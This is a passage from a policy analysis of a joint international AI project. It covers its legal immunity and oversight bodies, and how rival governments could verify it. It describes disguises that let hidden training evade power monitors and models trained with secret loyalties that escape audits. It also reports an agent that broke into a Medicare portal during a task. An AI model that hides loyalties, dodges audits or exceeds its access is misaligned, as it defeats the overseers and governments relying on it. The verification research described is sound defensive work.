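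Another of Dahl's arguments is harder to answer. In *The Past and Future of Democracy*, Dahl (1999) noted that most people take little part in politics beyond voting. In surveys across the European Community from 1973 to 1992, only 17% said they discussed politics frequently and 34% said they never did, yet large majorities supported democracy. Dahl's explanation was that people value having political rights even if they seldom use them. If so, citizens would lose something they care about by giving up the right to dismiss whoever controlled the most powerful AI, even if few would have voted on that issue.

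Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009), in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, think critics like Dahl put too much weight on participation. Democracies place courts and central banks beyond the direct reach of majorities because these bodies can resist special interests, protect minorities and improve public debate. International organisations can do the same. One of their better examples is the European Court of Human Rights, which had issued more than 8,000 judgments since 1960, about 80% of them in favour of the person bringing the case.

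Their argument fits a secret AI project badly in two respects. First, they rely on publicity to correct an organisation's mistakes. In 1991, for example, a trade panel ruled against an American law that protected dolphins from tuna fishing, but protests ensured that the decision never took effect. Nobody could have protested against the ruling if it had been classified. Second, they reassure readers that international organisations are weak compared with most democratic states and depend on those states for money and force, but a project that built AGI might not remain weak.

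Keohane and colleagues expect international bodies to strengthen democracy mainly where well-functioning democracies predominate among the members. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal would probably meet that condition, but WAICO's members probably would not.

Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, object that representation is what makes a government democratic, so other benefits cannot simply make up for its loss. An insulated body of experts may produce better policy, but that does not necessarily make it democratic. They also doubt that the benefits are real, because interest groups that have captured a legislature will try to capture an international organisation too, and most such organisations have no competitive elections in which voters could punish corrupt officials. An organisation can improve a country's policy only by doing something its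 government would not have done alone, and the further it goes, the more reason powerful groups have to block it or take it over.

Gartzke and Naoi seem right that nothing else can replace an election, but elections are a weak control on a classified programme. Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, recommends comparing international bodies with real democracies, and would give them the benefit of the doubt if they do about as well. He quotes Dahl's admission that even within democratic countries it is "notoriously difficult" for citizens to control many key decisions on foreign affairs. By this standard, voters in the lead state would lose little day-to-day control, because they had little over a secret programme to begin with. Their main loss would come after a scandal, when they could no longer be sure that electing a new government would end the programme.

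### Immunity from lawsuits

An American who thought a national project had broken the law could at least sue the government. International organisations usually have immunity, so national courts cannot hear claims from people they harm. Governments grant this immunity partly to stop the host country from using its own courts to control an organisation that belongs to all its members. A joint AI project would need that protection, since its host would have a very strong interest in controlling it.

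In October 2010 a cholera epidemic began in Haiti, where the UN had stationed peacekeepers from Nepal, a country where cholera was common. According to the victims' lawsuit, the UN had not screened the troops, and sewage from their base reached the Artibonite River, the main source of water for tens of thousands of people. The plaintiffs in a later suit, *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, said the epidemic killed about 10,000 people and sickened nearly a million.

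A 1946 convention makes the UN immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case. The convention also obliges the UN to provide another way to settle private claims. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but the UN never set one up, and in 2013 it refused to consider the victims' claims. The victims argued in court that the UN could not rely on its immunity because it had ignored its duty to settle claims.

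The plaintiffs lost in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016). Three Second Circuit judges reasoned that because the convention mentions only one exception to immunity, an express waiver, there are no others. They also gave weight to the view of the US government, which had intervened to support the UN's immunity. The UN never appeared in court. The US, its most powerful member, might have used the case to hold the organisation to account, but instead helped to protect it from the plaintiffs.

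The plaintiffs in *LaVenture* argued that the UN had waived its immunity by repeatedly promising to accept liability for this kind of damage, but a federal court dismissed their suit in 2017. Philip Alston, a human rights expert who reported to the UN, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016), a lawyer's commentary, argued that Alston was clearly wrong about the law but agreed that the UN should offer the victims some remedy. The UN apologised in December 2016 and proposed a $400 million programme, but governments contributed only a small fraction of the money.

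American law gives less protection to organisations that have no such convention. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, villagers from western India sued the World Bank's private-sector lending arm over a coal-fired power station it had helped finance. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that a 1945 statute gives international organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, which does not cover commercial activity in the United States. The villagers still lost, because lower courts found that their case mainly concerned conduct in India. A joint AI project could face similar suits over services it sold to American customers. But spying is not a commercial activity, so the ruling would not help someone whose messages the project had read.

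European judges also ask whether the person suing has another way to seek a remedy. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy had worked for years at a European Space Agency centre in Germany on contracts with outside firms, and they asked German courts to recognise them as the agency's employees. The courts refused to hear the case because the agency was immune. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights held that an important factor was whether the two men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. It decided that they did, since the agency had an appeals board and they could also try suing the firms.

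This gives organisations a reason to set up their own tribunals, but the court has not applied the test strictly to the UN. In 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, although they had no other way to bring a claim against the UN. The relatives had more success against the Netherlands, whose soldiers had been guarding the area for the UN. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state liable for 10% of the losses suffered by relatives of about 350 of the men. Victims of a joint AI project might likewise do better to sue a member government whose staff had taken part.

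A secret national project would be easier to sue than an international one, but the suits would still be hard to win. The government could ask a judge to dismiss the case to protect state secrets, as it did with El-Masri. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared surveillance under Section 702 could not sue, because they could not show that the government was sure to intercept their messages. The practical difference between the two kinds of project may therefore be small at first. But Congress can change the secrecy rules by passing a law, whereas it might have to break a treaty to remove an international organisation's immunity.

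### Kadi and the committee of governments

Governments that watch each other may all overlook the same individual's rights. After the attacks of September 2001, a UN Security Council committee added many names to a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and every country had to freeze their assets. The committee had the same 15 members as the Council, including the United States, Russia and China, and it added a proposed name unless a member objected within a short time. Keohane and colleagues criticise this process because the people listed had no hearing before an impartial body. They report that in Europe about 450 people and institutions lost access to their assets.

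Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman placed on the list in October 2001, challenged the EU regulation that put the list into effect in Europe. A lower EU court deferred to the Security Council in 2005, but in 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi. It held that the EU had to tell him the case against him and let him challenge it in court, even when carrying out a UN decision. The EU then gave Kadi a brief summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again, won in 2010, and won the final appeal in 2013.

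Any of the 15 governments on the committee could have kept Kadi off the list by objecting, but none did. That is some of the clearest evidence against relying on rival governments to protect individuals. The Court of Justice had no part in the committee's diplomacy, and Kadi could take his case there without first persuading a government to care about him.

However, the court could step in only because the UN cannot freeze a European bank account itself and needed EU law to do it. A joint AI project might not need such help. If it read people's messages on its own computers, there would be no regulation for a court to annul. Judges might be able to intervene only when a member country's police or border guards acted on what the project had told them.

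### Journalists and disclosure rules

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for records and sue if it refuses. But it exempts properly classified information about defence and foreign policy, and an agency may refuse to confirm that a record exists. A reporter who asked for a secret national project's test results would almost certainly get nothing.

Freedom of information law gives reporters little help in discovering a secret programme, but once part of the secret is out, it can help them find out who approved it. In April 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued, the US government released four memos in which Justice Department lawyers had approved CIA interrogation methods. In 2014 an appeals court ordered the release of a memo on killing American citizens with drones, partly because officials had already discussed its reasoning in public.

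International organisations generally write their own disclosure policies instead of following disclosure laws. The World Bank adopted a fairly generous policy in 2010. It releases documents by default unless an exception applies, and outside experts can hear some appeals. But one exception covers information that governments provide in confidence, and a requester cannot normally ask a national court to overrule the Bank. The EU goes further, because its courts can enforce a legal right to its documents. But the most sensitive security documents stay secret unless whoever supplied them agrees to their release.

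Originator control, a principle common among intelligence services and military alliances, would give every member of a joint project a veto over the publication of whatever it had supplied. It can also weaken domestic oversight. When a German parliamentary inquiry asked for the list of search terms that the NSA had given to German intelligence, the government refused because the United States had not consented. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016, reasoning that disclosure could damage cooperation between the two countries' services.

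A joint project could be more secretive than a national one. Under American rules, officials presume that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's confidential information would harm national security. A report on a model's misuse might be harder to obtain just because a British or Japanese official had contributed to it.

Journalists would probably get more leaks, which would make up for some of what they lose. Officials in several countries would know the project's secrets, and each country would have its own newspapers and opposition parties, at least if the members were democracies. Leaks started several of the reforms in American intelligence. But they depend on someone being willing to risk prison, and a leak that exposed an abuse could also help someone steal the project's secrets.

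### Replacements and their record

The World Bank's Inspection Panel began work in 1994. Its three members, who are independent of the Bank's management, can investigate whether the Bank broke its own policies. But the Bank's board decides what to do about their reports, and the Panel cannot award compensation. The Panel's first case concerned the planned Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from that project in 1995.

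The Panel had less effect on a more powerful government. In 2000 it criticised the Bank's preparation of a plan to resettle about 58,000 poor farmers in a part of western China where Tibetans and Mongols lived. When the Bank's board would not approve the plan as it stood, China withdrew its loan request and said it would fund the project itself. The complaint kept the Bank out of the project but could not stop it. A lead state with its own chips and a copy of the model could likewise carry on alone if an AI inspection panel objected.

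The European Parliament comes closest to giving voters power over an international executive. Citizens have elected it directly since 1979, and it can dismiss the whole European Commission with a two-thirds vote. In 1998 Paul van Buitenen, a Commission auditor, gave members of the Parliament evidence of fraud and favouritism. A motion to dismiss the Commission failed in January 1999, but independent experts then investigated, and the Commission resigned within hours of their report in March. Elected representatives can therefore force out the leaders of an international body if they have the treaty power to dismiss them and evidence from an insider.

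But the European Parliament began in 1952 as an assembly of national legislators and was first directly elected 27 years later. Forethought's treaty would expire no later than five years after AGI is developed. The EU's institutions also have the least power in the fields closest to a secret AI project. The Court of Justice has very limited jurisdiction over foreign and security policy, although it can review sanctions against individuals. National security remains each member state's own responsibility.

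Members could set up something like the assembly of 1952 much more quickly. Since 2017 a joint group of national and European legislators has questioned the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, though it cannot dismiss them. National parliaments could also instruct their own delegates. Before important EU negotiations, Danish ministers must present their position to a parliamentary committee and cannot go ahead if a majority opposes it. A committee with security clearance could review a delegate's position on an AI project in the same way, which would at least make the delegate answer to people who face an election.

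The UN Security Council responded to Kadi's case in 2009 by creating an ombudsperson's office to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. At first the office could only report to the committee. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends taking a name off, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Most people whose cases the office has completed have come off the list. Kadi came off in October 2012, before his final victory in court.

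Under this rule, deadlock among rival governments helps the individual. An AI project could adopt a similar rule, requiring it to stop using a model against a person unless every member agreed to continue. The ombudsperson still depends on governments for classified evidence, though. And people can ask for a review only if they know they are on the list, so an AI ombudsperson would need the power to open cases without a complaint.

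An independent supervisor also needs protection from the members. In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor ordered Europol to delete personal data about people with no established link to crime. By the end of June, EU governments and the European Parliament had changed the law to let Europol keep much of it. The supervisor had good information and the legal power to give orders, but the governments and the elected legislators both preferred to help the police.

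Governments could instead give up part of the project's immunity in its founding treaty. The World Bank's founding articles allow some lawsuits in national courts, which reassured the investors who bought its bonds. But when Susana Mendaro, a former employee, sued over alleged sexual harassment, an American appeals court ruled in 1983 that the Bank had waived its immunity only for suits that would help it do its work. After that ruling and *LaVenture*, drafters of a waiver for an AI project should assume that judges will read it narrowly. The treaty would have to specify who could sue, for what and in which court, and say that no further consent was needed.

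### Oversight without publishing the weights

A joint project would have to keep its model weights and some of its training methods and security arrangements secret. A thief could do much less with records of how each member voted, how much computing power each used, or how many complaints succeeded. The treaty could require the project to publish these records and let outside experts hear appeals. Members would probably resist publishing anything about military and intelligence uses, but even yearly totals would give journalists something to ask about.

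Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal is a useful model for handling individual claims. It hears complaints about surveillance from people who cannot prove that anybody spied on them. It can hold a public hearing on assumed facts to decide whether a programme would be lawful if it existed, and then look at the real records in private. In February 2015 the tribunal ruled against GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, for the first time. It held that the arrangements for receiving material from the NSA had been unlawful until the government disclosed some of the rules behind them.

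The tribunal was about 15 years old by then, and the case followed Snowden's leaks, so the tribunal is hardly a strict overseer. But its procedure deals with the obstacles that defeated El-Masri and the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. A similar tribunal could order an AI project to delete data, pay compensation or stop using a model in a particular way, without having the power to make it release the weights.

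| Substitute | What it could do | Main weakness in a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints panel | Investigate harm that people can see | Few victims of surveillance would know to complain |
| Committee of national legislators | Question the director and instruct delegates | Its members could not tell voters what they learned |
| Ombudsperson | Stop action against a person unless all members object | Governments might withhold the evidence |
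| Tribunal with closed hearings, and a waiver of immunity | Compensate victims and forbid unlawful uses | The lead state might ignore its orders |
| Directly elected parliament | Dismiss the director | It would probably take too long to create |

The tribunal and the ombudsperson look most promising, because they could examine how members used a model without revealing how it worked. A committee of legislators would be easier to set up, but it would have many of the faults of classified oversight at home. It would be more useful if it included opposition politicians from several countries, since they would have less reason to protect the governments that ran the project.

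The founding treaty would need to include all of these bodies, give them their own budgets and set a date by which they had to start work. The UN agreed to a claims commission for Haiti but never created it. Once a joint project had the most capable models in the world, its members would have even less reason to set up a tribunal that could rule against them.

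## Whether rival governments could inspect a frontier AI project

A tribunal reviewing an AI project in private would need records that the host had not altered. Rival governments would too, but they might find such records harder to get because the host would worry about what else their inspectors could learn.

### Access and theft

The simplest way to find out what an AI project is doing is to let foreign experts read its code, query its models and talk to its staff. But experts with that much access could copy the model weights or learn valuable training methods. Governments have good reason to worry, since American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists this tradeoff between transparency and security among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

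Narrower access can also leak secrets. A sensor on a chip's power cable can help show whether the chip is training a model. But Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A sensor installed to detect cheating might therefore also reveal the secrets the host is trying to protect.

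Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem, because no country wants a rival to study its warheads closely. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties with AI would be no worse than those overcome in nuclear arms control. This preparation includes developing private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware.

The conflict between inspection and secrecy might be milder inside a joint project, since the members' own engineers would already know some of the secrets. But splitting the weights so that no government holds a full copy would be pointless if inspectors could copy them. A rival that joined late would probably get less access than the founders, although it might have the strongest motive to inspect.

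### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how the two countries could check each other's promises. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which rely roughly on people, computation and equipment respectively. Each needs a specific claim to test. Inspectors might verify that certain chips ran only approved models, but nobody can verify that a project "does not abuse its power".

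| Approach | A claim it could check | What the inspecting government must trust | What the host must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Managers stopped work when a test revealed a danger | Staff are candid, and inspectors have seen every site | Inspectors will not steal |
| Proof | These chips ran only approved models | The host's records are complete | The check reveals only its result |
| Infrastructure | These chips are not training a model | Nobody has tampered with the sensors | The sensors record nothing else of value |

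Oversight is the most mature approach. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could start on-site inspections now, but these take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the strictest audits, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds whistleblower protection to these methods and warns that developers' self-reports do not replace outside oversight.

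An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, describes a form of proof in which one government runs an agreed program on its private data and the other sees only the result, with evidence that the right program ran on the right data. The idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

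Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes repeating some of the project's work rather than relying on purely mathematical proofs, which are probably not ready for frontier models. The host and the inspecting government would each supply computers that they trust, rerun a sample of the recorded work and compare the results. The Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggests a single data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya's version requires less trust because neither side would have to rely on the other's chips.

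Engineers have begun to build the parts. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, Amodo describes its own pilot of this method on one rack of Nvidia chips, and a test site run by another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Amodo sells engineering in this field, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat.

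### Working tests

The infrastructure approach has produced the most experimental results, mainly on whether outsiders can distinguish training from inference (the ordinary use of a finished model). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models.

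The researchers then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the others. It detected at least 99% of cases for three disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, which mixes small adjustments to a model with ordinary use. Adding a rule that checks for a brief dip in power raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

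*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector records what the chip's supply current looks like during permitted work, and a monitor raises an alarm at anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

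But the operator could ruin the method by cheating during the initial calibration recordings. After 90 seconds of training was added to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor could no longer detect one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings in person and later run secret training themselves to test the monitor. Kimpson used one small model on one chip, and the operator in the experiment did not adapt its disguises to the monitor.

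A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install and would probably reveal less about a model's design. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that took as few as two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. With that disguise, training a small model equally well took roughly two to four times as much computing. These results still need testing in a real data centre.

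Inspectors could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured about one gigabyte a second between two computers during training and about 10 kilobytes a second during inference. A limit of one megabyte a second stopped training from finishing in a reasonable time. But loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception that a host might exploit. The test used only four chips, and the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines.

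*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre. The device would send the inspecting government only hashes, short digital fingerprints that do not reveal the data. The host would keep the data and, if challenged, submit it to a secure facility to show that it matched the hashes.

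An optical splitter would let the host see everything the device sent to the inspectors, so no chip inside it would have to be trusted by both sides. The designers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building over the network, but it would not directly stop the work, and a lead state's officials might read the results on a screen instead.

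### Unauthorised training and secret use

Most of these tests detect training, but a joint project would be training models much of the time, so an unapproved training run at its main site could look much like an approved one. Power meters would be more useful at sites that members had declared for inference only. At the main site, inspectors would need to rerun parts of the training to check that it used the agreed code and data.

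*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the amount of computing in training as a stand-in for better rules, because the science of AI safety cannot yet support them. But a government that wanted a private version of a shared model would only need to adjust it slightly, and Gargiulo and Kulp found small adjustments the hardest kind of training to detect.

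A member could also do the work at a hidden site. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a discussion of Cankaya's proposal, a commenter objects that governments and companies could build data centres that inspectors don't know about. The author agrees that this is very important but treats it as a separate problem whose solutions are mostly political. Inspectors who track chip sales might find a large hidden site, but probably not a small one.

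Secret use of an approved model would be harder to catch. Suppose the lead state's intelligence service used it to search intercepted messages for dissidents. Power meter readings could be much the same as if the model were summarising medical papers, so inspectors would need to know what the users asked.

Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check that a project runs only approved models and avoids forbidden uses. An intelligence service would be unlikely to let rivals read the questions it asks a model, but it might let a program the members had agreed on examine them in a sealed facility and report only violations. The members would first have to agree on what counts as a violation.

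Random checks are also better at detecting large abuses than small ones. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only one in a million were false, the same number of checks would have about a 0.3% chance. A project that handled billions of requests could therefore conceal spying on a few journalists unless inspectors knew where to look.

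### Models loyal to one member

The hardest abuse to detect would be a model that secretly favoured one member. It might give every government good advice on most subjects but give Japan subtly worse advice during a trade dispute with the United States. Every member would be using the approved model for approved purposes, and the power readings and records could all be correct.

Researchers test inspection methods by training models to have a hidden behaviour and asking others to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another AI model to generate varied prompts, raised this to 58%.

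Even the 58% figure overstates the investigator's ability, because it could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A government that accused the United States of ten different things would persuade few others. The best tool also gave little advantage on the hardest models. But the investigator was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested five standard auditing techniques on models that secretly favoured one person or group in narrow circumstances. None of the techniques revealed the loyalty when the auditors did not know whom the model favoured. When the auditors did know, the techniques revealed it in at most 17% of attempts.

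Rivals would have one advantage, since a Chinese inspector would immediately suspect that an American-built model favoured the United States. The second result suggests that a correct suspicion is rarely enough. Lamerton and Roger had more success examining the training data. Another AI model could pick out suspicious examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms than when they were common.

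Seeing the data would therefore help more than questioning the finished model, but the data is one of the things a host would least want to share. Members of a joint project could be better placed than outside inspectors if their own staff helped choose the data. Direct access to the weights may matter less. In *AuditBench*, tools that examined the models' internal workings did worse than the best tools that only prompted them. However, in a 2025 experiment that Lamerton and Roger describe, Samuel Marks and colleagues found that examining a model's internals could reveal a hidden objective that direct questions did not.

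A newer method might reduce the conflict between access and security. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small part of each model. Models that already had the behaviour learned it faster. The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from an ordinary one, even when the examples did not exactly match the hidden behaviour.

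A host could let inspectors run this test through a controlled connection without giving them the weights. The inspectors would still need to guess roughly what the model was hiding. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and all these experiments used models much smaller than those a frontier project would build.

### The double black box

Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* describes why secret AI is especially hard to oversee. According to Lawfare's summary of an interview with Deeks, the outer box is national security secrecy, and inside it is an AI system whose decisions even its builders may not understand. Together, these make it harder for Congress, the courts and executive branch officials to check a president.

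Foreign experts could partly see inside the project, but they would not necessarily understand the AI system any better than its builders did. If the builders could not tell why a model had recommended arresting someone, a Dutch or Chinese engineer might not be able to either.

Several teams using different methods could find more than a single team would. In *AuditBench*, the investigator found a tendency to defer too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts using an automated testing tool called Petri, but in 17 using ordinary chat. Chat worked better for finding a hidden concern with animal welfare, with 60 successes to Petri's 37. Governments that developed their tests separately might therefore notice things the host had missed.

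Domestic overseers could use most of the same tools as foreign inspectors. Congress could require power meters and random checks in a national project, and American inspectors with security clearances would pose less risk of foreign theft. A president could still dismiss these inspectors or delay their access. The host of a joint project could also bar foreign inspectors from the building, but the other members would know that it had done so.

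Deeks expects international rules for national security AI to look more like the contested norms for cyber operations than the structured system of nuclear arms control. That seems likely for separate military programmes. Members of a joint project would have a better chance of building a structured system, because they could negotiate the right to inspect before the project had secrets to protect.

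### How quickly a government could find out

If inspectors visited every few months, engineers could change a model the day after it was certified, since adjusting a finished model can take just hours. One answer is to take a digital fingerprint of each approved version and keep checking that the project is running that version. Even a small change would then require a new review.

Reviews could also depend on the pace of the work instead of the calendar. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a report whenever the computing used for a model grows by a set amount or the model shows a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, it cites CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

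A recent accident shows how slow the process can be without such a system. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

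Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company waited another 29 days before emailing a government inbox meant for security tips from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after the email was sent.

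The process took about three months. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Australia is a close American ally and one of the founders in Forethought's plan, but neither fact helped it learn about an intrusion into its own systems.

An Australian official inside a joint project might have shortened the month-long delay between OpenAI recording the breach and sending its email. But the right to read the logs would not have helped during the first eight weeks unless somebody was checking them. Australia's own procedures also added more than a week, so each member would need staff ready to receive a warning at any hour.

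Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September the United States and China proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Like the Paris pledges to share warnings, it would be most useful for accidents.

To detect deliberate misuse, the members would need alarms that reached all of them at once without the host's approval. They would also need far fewer false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip, and at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but members would probably still have to combine many signals or use one meter for a whole building, which Kimpson and colleagues have tried only in simulation.
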